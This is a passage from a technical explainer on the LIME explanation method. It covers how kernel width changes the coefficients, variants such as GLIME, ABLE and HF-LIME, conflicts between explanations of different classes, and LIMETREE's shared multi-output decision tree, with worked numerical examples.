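In *Explaining the Explainer*, Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg derive the limiting values of LIME's coefficients for tabular data. They assume a linear black box, $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$, copies drawn from a Gaussian with the same spread for every feature, and no penalty. Each feature is split into four ranges, as in LIME's default. The weight of a copy $z$ is $\exp(-\lVert z - x\rVert^2 / 2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the width and the distance is between the original values rather than the on/off codes.

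Their formula for the limit looks complicated, but it can be rearranged into a simple one:

$$w_j = a_j\,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})$$

Here $m_{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average value of feature $j$ among copies in the same range as the explained input, and $m_{\text{out}}$ is the weighted average among all other copies. So the coefficient is the black box's slope multiplied by the difference between these averages. It is zero whenever the averages are equal, however steep the slope.

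Suppose a feature has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and quartile cuts at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The explained input has the value 0.5, and the slope is 10.

| Width $\nu$ | Average inside the range | Average outside it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −1.9 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | +1.3 |
| Very large | 0.32 | −0.11 | +4.3 |

Depending on the width, the coefficient can be positive, negative or zero, even though the black box always responds to this feature in the same way. At a width of 0.4, most of the weight outside the range falls on values just above 0.67, because 0.5 is closer to that cut than to 0. Leaving the range then usually means a higher value and a higher output, so being inside it gets a negative coefficient. At large widths, leaving the range usually means a lower value. The previous section described the same difficulty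 with middle ranges, but here the width determines which side of the range has more weight.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate this with ten features and the black box $10x_1 - 10x_2$. With 10,000 copies and a width of 1, LIME's coefficients settle at about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. The eight unused features get approximately zero. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ disappears but that of $x_1$ does not. Twenty repetitions would wrongly reassure a user that $x_2$ is unimportant, because they would all give it a coefficient near zero. Garreau and von Luxburg give no rule for choosing a width that avoids this, and they advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients.

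The sequel, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, stays much closer to the software. It allows any bounded black box and any ranges, and it uses LIME's default weights, $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features outside the explained input's ranges. The only important departure is the missing penalty, which makes practically no difference at the default settings of 5,000 copies and a wide kernel. If the width is very large and there are $p$ ranges per feature, the limit is

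$$w_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in its range}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

For the loan applicant with a high income, the black box's average output is 0.633 in the top income range and 0.433 over all nine cells. With three ranges, the coefficient is $1.5 \times (0.633 - 0.433) = 0.30$, the same as in the earlier calculation with one case per cell.

The default weights treat all values outside a range alike, however far away they are. The sequel's general formula implies that the width then makes no difference if the black box is a sum of separate effects, so the disappearance of $x_2$ depends on measuring distance between the original values. The sequel reports that coefficients can still cancel out at certain widths, but with these weights that requires an interaction between features. In the review "not good", for example, the effect of "good" is −0.30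 when "not" is present and +0.40 when it is absent. With the kernel used for the picture of the dog, the coefficient of "good" is −0.30 at a width of 0.25, almost exactly zero at a width of 1, and +0.05 with equal weights.

In the limit, all applicants in the same cell get the same explanation, but someone who earns $59,900 may get a completely different one from someone who earns $60,100.

LIME's default neighbourhood for tables is also very wide. The sequel gives the default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, at which a copy that shares no range with the explained input still has a weight of 0.51. Sources differ on the default: with 13 features, this formula gives about 3.1, the 2020 paper's gives 9.75, and the one used by Shrestha and colleagues gives about 2.7. Even at 2.7, such a copy has a weight of 0.41, and Shrestha and colleagues say that a width like this is not truly local. However, the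 sequel's guarantees are satisfactory only for wide kernels. For widths below 1 and more than about ten features, they require too many copies to be practical.

### Earlier repairs

Researchers had proposed many remedies by 2024, and they differ in which of the two problems they address.

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) deals with random variation by using a statistical test to choose the number of copies. By the central limit theorem, an average over $n$ independent copies approximately follows a bell curve whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is large. The software can therefore estimate whether a new sample would be likely to change the explanation, and draw more copies if so. Suppose LIME estimates the gap between two features' importance with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A gap of 0.02 is two standard deviations from zero with 10,000 copies, but a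 gap of 0.01 needs 40,000 copies for the same confidence. S-LIME doesn't change the neighbourhood, so the explanation becomes more reliable but still describes the same region. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos describe S-LIME as adjusting the kernel width instead, so their test results for it may not apply to the original method.

According to Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, BayLIME replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior belief about the coefficients and updates it with the sampled copies. In a simple case, the result is a weighted average of the prior value and the run's own estimate. Suppose the prior value for a feature is 0.20 and has the same weight as 100 copies. Two runs of 100 copies each that estimate 0.30 and 0.23 then give 0.25 and 0.215. The prior halves the difference between the runs, but if the true limit is 0.40, it also moves both results further from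 it. The extra stability comes from information that the black box did not supply, so its value depends on how accurate that information is.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested BayLIME without such knowledge, using a neutral prior centred on zero, and found it less stable than ordinary LIME on all eight data sets. This result is weak evidence of how BayLIME would perform with a well-informed prior, which is the reason to use it.

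GLIME corrects the mismatch between where LIME samples and where it puts the weight by building the kernel into the sampling. It draws close copies more often, so it doesn't have to weight them afterwards. For the two-segment picture at the default width, it draws the original about half the time, each version with one segment covered about a quarter of the time, and the version with both covered about once in 6,000 draws. An ordinary unweighted fit then gives the face 0.03, as the weighted fit did. For a picture with 50 segments, a sampler could cover each segment with a probability of 10%, so that most copies would have about five covered. If the sampling matches the old kernel, GLIME converges to the same explanation as LIME, but faster. With a different sampling distribution, it describes a different neighbourhood, as LIME does with a different width.

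Later tests of GLIME found different benefits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that its average fidelity was 0.66, compared with 0.51 for LIME, and that the two methods were equally stable. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) found the same average fidelity for both, 0.502, and slightly better stability for GLIME.

For each input, OptiLIME searches for the kernel width that best combines fidelity and stability. This is convenient for users who do not know which width to choose. However, the search favours neighbourhoods that are easy to describe, which may not be the ones the user cares about, and two inputs may get explanations at quite different scales.

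Kleinlein and colleagues tested two of their proposals on 25 reference pictures: more realistic copies, with segments blurred or otherwise distorted rather than painted over, and a perceptual distance, MS-SSIM. They distorted each picture at four strengths and explained a vision transformer's top prediction for the clear and distorted versions. The two explanations were closer on average with MS-SSIM than with cosine distance, for every kind of distortion and sampling. With cosine distance, matching the sampling to the distortion also brought the explanations closer, for example by using blurred copies to explain blurred photographs.

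This experiment measures robustness to changes in the picture, not stability between runs. The score was the squared difference between the importance values of corresponding pixels, so it may also fall because the values are smaller. Slightly blurring a segment will usually affect a prediction less than painting over it, which would tend to make the values smaller. Blurring also changes the meaning of a coefficient, which then shows how much the detail in a segment matters, whereas a coefficient from covered copies is meant to show what happens without the segment.

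### Moving the neighbourhood to the boundary

A local surrogate can learn little if the model's predictions barely vary around the explained input. For example, a bank's model might give an applicant, and everyone similar to her, a 99% chance of approval. She may be more interested in what would have led to a refusal. According to Shrestha and colleagues, LS-LIME, which Laugel and colleagues proposed in 2018, therefore samples around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

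ABLE extends this idea with adversarial attacks, algorithms that search for a small change to an input that changes its predicted class. ABLE first creates 150 points close to the explained input by adding limited random noise. One attack pushes each point just across the boundary, and another pushes the result back to the original side. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to the resulting 150 pairs of points, which bracket the nearest part of the boundary.

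Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six tabular data sets with three kinds of neural network each, explaining 100 predictions per data set and averaging over ten random seeds. They compared LIME and three of its variants with four versions of ABLE, each using a different attack. They measured fidelity by R-squared, and stability by the Jaccard index between the top five features before and after adding a little noise to the explained input.

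| Method | Needs the network's gradients | Mean fidelity | Mean stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD attack | Yes | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with FGSM attack | Yes | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump attack | No | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| GLIME | No | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| LIME | No | 0.502 | 0.878 |

The best version of ABLE had higher fidelity than every competitor in 16 of the 18 combinations of data set and network. But three of the four versions use the network's internal gradients, so they can't explain a black box in the strict sense. The HopSkipJump version can explain one, and it had higher fidelity than every competitor in 12 of the 18 combinations. It was slightly less stable than GLIME on average, although the paper reports that all versions of ABLE were more stable than the baselines. It took two to four seconds per explanation, while LIME took about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

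The fidelity scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood. LIME had to match the network over a wide region, and ABLE only within a small radius. The radius probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since making it five times as large reduced ABLE's fidelity only from 0.908 to 0.890. Testing all the methods on the same points would show how much of ABLE's advantage is real.

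ABLE's coefficients show which features separate the two classes at the nearest boundary, while LIME's show how the probability changes around the explained input. The two may be almost the same for an applicant who was narrowly refused, but if she was refused by a wide margin, the boundary is far away and the features that matter there may have little effect on her current score.

### Surrogates that can bend

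Another way to improve the fit is to keep the neighbourhood and replace the linear equation. HF-LIME, by Shrestha and colleagues, adds up hinge functions such as $\max(0, \text{income} - 60{,}000)$, which is zero up to $60,000 and then rises in a straight line. Combining several of these lets the surrogate change slope wherever the black box does. HF-LIME also samples directly from the neighbourhood by picking a random direction from the explained input, then drawing a distance from a distribution based on the kernel.

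Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and LEMON on five tabular data sets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. LEMON uses the same sampling as HF-LIME but keeps a linear surrogate, so it helps to separate the effects of the two changes. Unlike in the ABLE experiments, the test points came from the same distribution for every method. For a random forest trained on the wine data, the average errors (RMSE) at four of the widths were:

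| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 (default) | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.545 | 0.120 | 0.065 |

Across all the experiments, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, while HF-LIME's was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better sampling and does not require a more complicated surrogate. LEMON did better than HF-LIME in a few cases, such as a neural network trained on the breast cancer data at the default width, where LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

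Like LIME, HF-LIME describes how the output changes around the explained input at a chosen width. The paper calls HF-LIME more stable, but it measures stability by the spread of errors across explained inputs and does not test whether the coefficients stay the same when the method runs again. The explanation is less detailed than the surrogate because HF-LIME combines the hinge functions for each feature into one importance value. For example, if a higher income helps up to $60,000 and makes no difference after that, the user may not see the change.

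Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced the linear equation with a neural decision tree. They first fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed samples. Then they convert it into a small neural network in which each yes-or-no split becomes a gradual transition, and adjust all the splits together to match the black box more closely. The black box in their experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers. These are averages over their eight data sets, calculated from the published results, with stability measured by the cosine similarity of repeated runs:

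| Method | Mean fidelity | Mean stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with a linear surrogate | 0.51 | 0.994 |
| DLIME | 0.48 | 1.000 |
| BayLIME, neutral prior | 0.60 | 0.937 |
| LIME with an ordinary tree | 0.60 | 0.990 |
| GLIME | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| LIME with a neural decision tree | 0.75 | 0.955 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on six of the eight data sets. GLIME did better on the other two, breast cancer and Ames house prices, and even the ordinary linear surrogate beat the neural tree on house prices (0.865 against 0.713). The neural tree's advantage grew with the number of layers in the black box. With three or more hidden layers, the linear surrogate's R-squared was often below 0.2.

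The neural tree was less stable than the linear surrogate on all eight data sets. The gap was largest on Digits, a set of handwritten numerals, where the tree scored 0.816 and the linear surrogate 0.980. Some loss of stability is to be expected, because a flexible model can fit chance features of each sample along with the black box's behaviour. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may even be useful, because it increases the chance of finding an especially faithful explanation. That would help only a user who runs the method many times and checks the fidelity of each result, since a single run doesn't show how its explanation compares with others.

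They also prove that a neural tree's output changes smoothly as the input changes, whereas an ordinary tree's output jumps at each split. But the proof covers a single fitted tree, and LIME fits a new one for every input it explains. In their comparison of explanations for neighbouring inputs, the neural tree's explanations were more alike than the linear surrogate's on four of the eight data sets and less alike on the other four.

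## Why can LIME explanations of different classes conflict?

LIME and most of its variants estimate the probability of one class at a time. Sokol and Flach point out that this makes each surrogate a one-against-the-rest explainer. A surrogate for "tennis ball" explains the probability of "tennis ball" and, by subtraction, of "not tennis ball", which lumps all the other classes together.

A user therefore can't tell from a fall in one class's probability which class gains. In the running example, the black box gives "tennis ball" a probability of 0.05 both when only the face is visible and when both segments are covered. Even a perfect surrogate for "tennis ball" would give these two pictures the same value, although the black box predicts "golden retriever" for one (0.85) and "Labrador" for the other (0.60).

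A class's probability alone may not show whether that class ranks first. A class with a probability above 0.5 must rank first, but below that, its rank depends on how the black box divides the remaining probability among the other classes. In the photograph of the dog and the guitar, "electric guitar" ranks first with 0.32. In the running example, "golden retriever" has 0.35 when both segments are covered, but ranks second.

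This problem doesn't arise with only two classes, because the surrogate for "refuse" is the surrogate for "approve" with the signs of its coefficients reversed and its intercept subtracted from 1. With three or more classes, a user who wants to know which class would replace "tennis ball" has to ask for more explanations and combine them. Sokol and Flach warned in 2020 that people who do this may draw conclusions with no theoretical basis. Combining linear surrogates does have a theoretical basis, but only under certain conditions.

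### Consistency, stability and faithfulness

Explanations of several classes for one input have class consistency if they don't contradict each other. If every class has a surrogate, a simple test is to choose an on/off vector and check that the surrogates' estimates sum to 1, as the black box's probabilities do. This test doesn't suit a black box that scores each label independently and can tag a photograph as both "dog" and "ball". Surrogates can also pass the test and still give impossible probabilities. In the running example, the three linear surrogates estimate 0.85, 0.1975 and −0.0475 for the original picture, which sum to 1 although one of them is negative.

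Stability means that LIME's explanation of a class stays the same between runs, while class consistency means that its explanations of different classes agree with each other. Fixing the random seed makes LIME produce the same explanations every time, including any contradictions between them.

Class consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Three surrogates that each always predicted one third would be consistent and stable, but useless. However, surrogates that match the black box perfectly for every class must be consistent, so an inconsistency proves that at least one surrogate is wrong. If the estimated probabilities for three classes add up to 1.29 instead of 1, at least one of them is off by about 0.097 or more. Anyone with the surrogates' intercepts and coefficients can do this check without access to the black box, although it doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

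### When separate linear fits agree

Suppose LIME uses the same copies, weights and features for every class. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row per copy, containing a 1 for the intercept followed by the copy's on/off vector. Let $W$ be a diagonal matrix of the weights, and $y_c$ the list of probabilities that the black box gives class $c$ on the copies. The least-squares intercept and coefficients for that class are

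$$\hat w_c = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W\, y_c$$

Everything in front of $y_c$ is the same for all classes, so the coefficients are linear in the target. Adding up the targets and then fitting gives the same result as fitting each one and then adding up the coefficients:

$$\sum_c \hat w_c = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W \sum_c y_c = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W\, \mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, which appears because the probabilities for each copy sum to 1. The right-hand side is the best fit to a target that is always 1. An intercept of 1 and coefficients of 0 fit that target exactly, so across the classes, the intercepts sum to 1 and each feature's coefficients sum to 0.

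The running example confirms this:

| | Tennis ball | Golden retriever | Labrador | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0 | 0.4675 | 0.5325 | 1 |
| Ball | +0.75 | −0.535 | −0.215 | 0 |
| Face | +0.10 | +0.265 | −0.365 | 0 |

The rows show that, on average, covering the ball lowers the probability of "tennis ball" by 0.75 and raises that of "golden retriever" by 0.535 and "Labrador" by 0.215.

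The result also holds for ridge regression if the penalty excludes the intercept. Ridge coefficients are linear in the target, and an intercept of 1 with coefficients of 0 fits the constant target perfectly and incurs no penalty. For example, with one copy of each version and a penalty strength of 1, every coefficient in the table would be half as large, and the sums would not change.

This agreement depends on the intercept. Without one, each segment's coefficients in the running example would sum to two thirds across the classes, so the estimates would add up to 1.33 for the original picture and 0 with both segments covered, instead of 1. A lasso penalty can also break the agreement, because lasso coefficients are not linear in the target.

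It might seem that fitting all the linear surrogates together would make them more consistent, but it would change nothing. The joint loss is a sum with one part per class:

$$\sum_c \sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f_c(z) - g_c(z')\bigr)^2$$

Each class's coefficients appear only in that class's part of the loss, so minimising the parts separately also minimises the total. Requiring the estimates to sum to 1 would make no difference, since the estimates from separate fits already do. A joint fit can help only if it makes the classes share something that would otherwise be chosen separately for each, such as which features to use.

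### One feature per class

LIME often shortens an explanation by keeping only a few features, and it chooses them separately for each class. If it keeps one feature per class in the running example, "tennis ball" keeps the ball (+0.75), "golden retriever" also keeps the ball (−0.535), and "Labrador" keeps the face (−0.365). Refitting changes the intercepts to 0.05, 0.60 and 0.425. These are the new estimates:

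| Version of the picture | Tennis ball | Golden retriever | Labrador | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both segments kept | 0.80 | 0.065 | 0.06 | 0.925 |
| Only the ball kept | 0.80 | 0.065 | 0.425 | 1.29 |
| Only the face kept | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Neither kept | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.425 | 1.075 |

The sums average 1 over the four pictures, but none equals 1. With both segments covered, the surrogates rank "golden retriever" first, but the black box ranks "Labrador" first. The two-feature surrogates ranked the two classes correctly, predicting 0.5325 for "Labrador" and 0.4675 for "golden retriever".

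The explanations also contradict each other. According to the "Labrador" surrogate, covering the face raises that class's probability by 0.365. The other two surrogates don't use the face, so they predict no matching decrease in their classes. When the ball is covered, "tennis ball" loses 0.75 and "golden retriever" gains 0.535, but no class gains the remaining 0.215 because the "Labrador" surrogate ignores the ball.

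Each choice of feature is reasonable for its own class, since the ball affects "golden retriever" more than the face does but affects "Labrador" less. LIME would make the same choices even if it drew a million copies.

Choosing one feature for all three classes would restore consistency. The ball has the larger total effect, so all three surrogates would use it. With both segments covered, they would estimate 0.05 for "tennis ball", 0.60 for "golden retriever" and 0.35 for "Labrador". These estimates sum to 1, but they are still wrong for this picture and still put "golden retriever" first. The surrogates don't use the face, so each one averages the model's predictions for the picture that shows only the face and the picture that shows neither segment.

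Separate decision trees have the same problem, even if nobody limits their features beforehand. The training algorithm picks each tree's splits to fit that tree's target, so trees for different classes usually split on different features or in a different order. In the running example, three trees with one split each would give exactly the estimates in the table. Sokol and Flach warn that separate surrogates may produce competing or contradictory explanations. LIMETREE avoids this by using the same splits for all classes.

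### Separate samples and missing classes

Explanations can also conflict because LIME drew different copies for different classes. In the two lopsided samples of eight copies from the previous section, the face's coefficients are:

| Sample | Tennis ball | Golden retriever | Labrador | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly with the ball | +0.15 | +0.1475 | −0.2975 | 0 |
| Mostly without the ball | +0.05 | +0.3825 | −0.4325 | 0 |

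The explanations of the classes agree when they all use the same sample. But if the explanation of "golden retriever" comes from the second sample and the other two come from the first, the coefficients sum to 0.235, which wrongly implies that showing the face increases the total probability of the classes. This conflict shrinks as the number of copies grows, unlike the conflict caused by feature selection. Using a different kernel width for each class would cause a conflict that more copies would not remove, because each width describes a different neighbourhood.

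Separate samples are riskier when the black box is overconfident, with probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Sokol and Flach note that the surrogate for any class except the top one may be very sensitive to the sample. The black box might give such a class a probability near 0 on most copies and near 1 on a few, so the surrogate's coefficients depend heavily on whether LIME draws those few.

Even if the fits agree, showing only some of the classes can hide part of a segment's effect. An image network may have a thousand classes, and few people would read a thousand explanations. If the running example showed only the top two classes for the original picture, the ball's coefficients would be +0.75 and −0.535, and the user wouldn't know that the remaining 0.215 goes to "Labrador". "Labrador" has a probability of only 0.02 on the original picture, so a list based on that picture leaves it out,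 even though it is the most probable class when both segments are covered.

A simple improvement would be to add a row for "all other classes". This would need no extra queries, because the row's coefficients are minus the sums of those shown. The software could also choose classes by their highest probability on any of the copies, although with many unnatural copies this might add irrelevant classes.

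LIME's default display for images can also confuse people, because it shows only segments with positive coefficients. In the running example, the face would appear in the explanations of both "tennis ball" and "golden retriever", and the explanation of "Labrador" would be empty. These explanations are consistent, because showing the face moves probability from "Labrador" to the other two classes. But the display hides the face's negative coefficient for "Labrador", which would explain this.

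### What LIME's software shares between classes

According to its documentation, lime, the Python package that implements the method, generates one set of neighbourhood data and then learns linear models on it to explain each class. In the released code, a single call draws the copies, records the black box's probabilities for all classes and measures the distances once. It then selects features and fits a ridge regression separately for each requested class. The ridge penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, so feature selection is the only step in a single call that can make the linear surrogates conflict.

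Whether it does so depends on the default settings, which differ by type of data:

| Data | Classes explained by default | Maximum features per class | Can the selected features differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | The five most probable | 100,000 | Not in practice, since all segments fit within the limit |
| Text | One | 10 | Yes, with more than 10 distinct words |
| Tables | One | 10 | Yes, with more than 10 features |

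For text and tables, LIME by default explains only the class with index 1, which may not be the predicted class. A user explaining several classes can turn feature selection off so that every surrogate uses all the features. To keep the explanations short, the user can then display the same few features for every class. Each displayed feature's coefficients will still sum to 0 across the classes if all the classes are included.

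Explanations can also conflict if the user requests the classes in separate calls. Each call draws new perturbed copies of the input, even if the user set a seed when creating the explainer, because the second call continues the random sequence where the first one stopped. For images, each call also picks a new seed for the segmentation unless the user supplies one, so the segments may change too.

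The risk of conflict is therefore smaller for LIME's usual image explanations than Sokol and Flach's general warning suggests. In their experiments, they ran LIME without feature selection to give it the highest possible fidelity, which also removed the main cause of conflict between its linear surrogates. The warning applies more strongly to short explanations of text classification with many classes, and to separate trees for each class.

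### The case for explaining several classes

People often want to know why the black box predicted one class rather than another, such as "tennis ball" rather than "golden retriever". With three classes, there are six such questions, plus three of the form "why this class and not anything else?" Answering each one separately would produce nine explanations, which might be based on different features.

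If the linear surrogates are consistent, subtracting their coefficients gives the comparisons between classes. For "tennis ball rather than golden retriever", the ball's coefficient is $0.75 - (-0.535) = 1.285$ and the face's is $0.10 - 0.265 = -0.165$. The face raises the probability of "tennis ball", but on average it raises that of "golden retriever" more, so it counts against "tennis ball" in this comparison. Someone who saw only the explanation of "tennis ball" would get the face's sign wrong. If each class's explanation included only one feature, the subtraction would give the face no effect.

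Sokol and Flach also argue that explanations of a single class tend only to justify the system's conclusion. Citing earlier research, they say that this narrows the possibilities people consider and can lead them to rely on the system too much or stop them from trusting it at all. They favour the computer scientist Tim Miller's idea of hypothesis-driven decision support, in which the system offers evidence about several possible answers instead of recommending one for the user to accept or reject. This is meant to keep people involved and use their expertise.

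Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a rash is eczema, psoriasis or a fungal infection. If she sees only an explanation of "eczema", she is likely to check whether the highlighted patches look like eczema. Explanations of all three could show her that the same patches support psoriasis almost as strongly, which might prompt her to order a test. But she can only compare the explanations fairly if they are consistent. If the explanation of "psoriasis" leaves out a patch, she can't tell whether the patch is irrelevant to psoriasis or fell just below the cutoff for inclusion.

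Some questions require an explanation of only one class. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can look for it in the explanation of the predicted class. A bank that sends every payment with a fraud probability above 0.8 to an investigator may need to know only what raises that probability.

Explaining more classes takes little extra computing time, since the black box already returns every class's probability for each copy. The main drawback is that the reader has more numbers to compare. For a picture with 11 segments, explaining five classes produces 55 coefficients instead of 11, and the reader may overlook the few that matter.

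## How does LIMETREE explain several classes with one tree?

Separate surrogates can contradict each other because each one may rely on different features. LIMETREE instead fits a single decision tree, called a multi-output regression tree, to all the explained classes. Each branching point tests whether one segment of the picture is visible, and each leaf holds one probability per class. A picture lands in the same leaf whichever class the user asks about, so the explanations of "tennis ball" and "golden retriever" depend on the same segments.

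### Earlier tree surrogates

Sokol and Flach mention two earlier uses of decision trees as local surrogates. Van der Waa and colleagues' local foil trees (2018) are classification trees that separate one class from all the others. Shi and colleagues (2019) fitted a shallow regression tree and used its structure as the explanation.

A classification tree learns only which class comes first, so it loses the probabilities. In their preprint, Sokol and Flach compare a picture that a network rates 49% Labrador and 48% golden retriever with one that it rates 98% Siberian husky. A classification tree would treat both predictions as equally clear. In the running example, it would not show that covering the face lowers "tennis ball" from 0.90 to 0.70, because "tennis ball" comes first either way. A tree that only separates one class from the rest also merges the remaining classes.

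LIMETREE fits a single regression tree that predicts the probabilities of several classes using the same splits. An ordinary regression tree predicts the probability of only one class, so explaining three classes would take three trees.

### How the tree chooses a split

The tree grows by repeated splitting, like the one that learnt income ranges in the loan example. Here each split separates the copies that show a segment from those that hide it, and the software picks the segment that leaves the probabilities of all the classes, taken together, most alike within the two new groups. For a group $S$, the remaining error is

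$$Q(S) = \sum_{c}\sum_{z' \in S} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f_c(z) - \bar f_c(S)\bigr)^2$$

Here $\bar f_c(S)$ is the weighted average probability of class $c$ in the group. The best split has the smallest total error over its two groups. When the splitting stops, each group becomes a leaf that predicts the group's averages, because the average is the single value with the smallest squared error.

The running example offers two possible first splits. With equal weights, they leave these errors:

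| Class | Split on the ball | Split on the face |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 0.0200 | 0.5725 |
| Golden retriever | 0.12545 | 0.34145 |
| Labrador | 0.15145 | 0.06445 |
| Total | 0.2969 | 0.9784 |

The ball is easily the better split, although a tree for "Labrador" alone would have split on the face. The leaf for pictures with the ball predicts 0.80 for "tennis ball", 0.065 for "golden retriever" and 0.135 for "Labrador". The leaf for pictures without it predicts 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, and each leaf's predictions add up to 1.

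Three separate one-split trees would have a total error of 0.2099, compared with 0.2969 for the shared tree, because the "Labrador" tree could split on the face. But those separate trees are the surrogates from the previous section, whose estimates added up to 1.29 for the picture with only the ball, so with trees this small, the slightly more accurate option is inconsistent across classes.

Sokol and Flach use the multi-output tree in scikit-learn, a Python package for machine learning. They point out that the classes' probabilities are strongly related, since a rise in one usually means a fall in another. The software adds up the splitting criterion over the outputs, according to a reply in *Need for multioutput multivariate algorithm for Random Forest in Python* (2020), a thread on the package's mailing list. It therefore doesn't model the relation directly, but the tree still preserves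 it by averaging every class over the same copies.

Summing squared errors also makes the splits depend mostly on the classes whose probabilities vary most. A class whose probability only varies between 0 and 0.02 has almost no influence, even if it is the one the user wants to know about.

### Loss, complexity and stopping

To measure the fidelity of the whole tree, LIMETREE extends LIME's averaged loss to a set of classes $C$:

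$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \frac{\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c \in C}\bigl(f_c(z) - g_c(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)}$$

Here $g_c(z')$ is the tree's estimate for class $c$. The squared differences add up to at most 2, which happens when the black box gives one class a probability of 1 and the tree gives 1 to another, so the factor of ½ keeps the loss between 0 and 1. The one-split tree has a loss of $0.2969 / 8 = 0.037$, where the 8 is the number of pictures, four, times 2 for the factor of ½.

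With only one class, the formula omits the ½. Adding a second class that the tree fits perfectly would therefore halve the loss without improving the fit to the first, and a one-class loss is not directly comparable with a three-class one.

Sokol and Flach give two ways to measure a tree's complexity:

$$\Omega(g) = \frac{\text{depth}(g)}{d} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Omega(g) = \frac{\text{width}(g)}{2^d}$$

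Depth is the largest number of tests between the top of the tree and a leaf, and width is the number of leaves. With eight segments, a lopsided tree in which one branch ends at every level has a depth of 8 but only nine leaves. Its complexity is 1 when measured by depth, the same as for a tree with all 256 leaves, but 0.035 when measured by width. Depth is the natural measure for drawing the tree or reading its rules, while width may suit a lopsided tree better.

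As written, LIMETREE's objective is to minimise the sum of complexity and loss, like LIME's. This gives a poor result in the running example. A tree with no splits has a depth of 0, and therefore a complexity of 0, and a loss of 0.149. One split lowers the loss to 0.037 but raises the complexity to 0.5, so the sum is lower for the tree with no splits, which makes the same prediction for every picture.

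The algorithm avoids this with a user-chosen limit $\epsilon$ on the loss. It draws the copies, runs the black box on them and computes their weights once. Then it fits a tree with at most one level of splits and calculates the loss. If the loss is above $\epsilon$, it allows another level and fits again, until the loss is low enough or the tree reaches its maximum depth. (In the preprint, the inequality in the stopping condition is reversed, which would end the loop while the loss was still high.) The result is the base tree, the shallowest one that is accurate enough. Growing it is quick, because every test on an on/off feature has the same threshold, and it needs no further queries to the black box.

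The choice of $\epsilon$ doesn't determine how accurate the tree is on any particular picture. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01. With equal weights, the one-split tree's loss exceeds this limit, so the loop adds a second level. With LIME's default weights, the same split has a loss of about 0.008, so the loop stops. The picture with both segments covered has little effect on that loss. For that picture, the tree still ranks "golden retriever" first, with a probability of about 0.85, while the black box ranks "Labrador" first.

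A tree also needs many leaves to describe some simple black boxes. If each of eight segments added its own fixed amount to a probability, a linear equation would match the black box exactly with nine numbers. A tree would need all 256 leaves, because any two pictures that differed in one segment would need different predictions. In the running example, the linear surrogates with both segments have a loss of 0.010, lower than the one-split tree's 0.037. Adding a second level of splits gives the tree the lower loss, because it can then represent the interaction that the linear surrogates leave out.

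### Can the probabilities in a leaf add up to more than 1?

Sokol and Flach write that averaging several classes' probabilities may give values that add up to more than 1, and suggest rescaling them. A plain average over shared copies can't do this. For any group $S$,

$$\sum_{c \in C} \bar f_c(S) = \frac{\sum_{z' \in S} \pi_x(z) \sum_{c \in C} f_c(z)}{\sum_{z' \in S} \pi_x(z)} \le 1$$

The black box's probabilities for the explained classes add up to at most 1 on every copy, so the average of these totals is also at most 1. The total could exceed 1 only if the black box scored each label independently or if each class had its own tree.

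The total can easily be less than 1, though, when the tree models only some of the classes, and rescaling would then be misleading. If the running example's tree modeled only "tennis ball" and "golden retriever", its leaf for a covered ball would hold 0.05 and 0.60. Rescaling would turn these into 0.08 and 0.92, hiding the 0.35 that belongs to "Labrador". Showing the missing 0.35 as "other classes" would be more accurate.

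### Correcting the leaves

A leaf usually groups several versions of the picture, and its average may not match the black box's prediction for any of them. When only the ball is covered, the base tree estimates 0.60 for "golden retriever", while the black box gives 0.85. This error is awkward because covering only the ball is the change a user is most likely to ask about.

LIMETREE's second variant, the corrected tree, makes each leaf exact at one point, called its minimal point. This is the on/off vector that reaches the leaf with the fewest features removed, and so with the most ones:

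$$m_t = \underset{z' \text{ in leaf } t}{\arg\max}\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} z'_i$$

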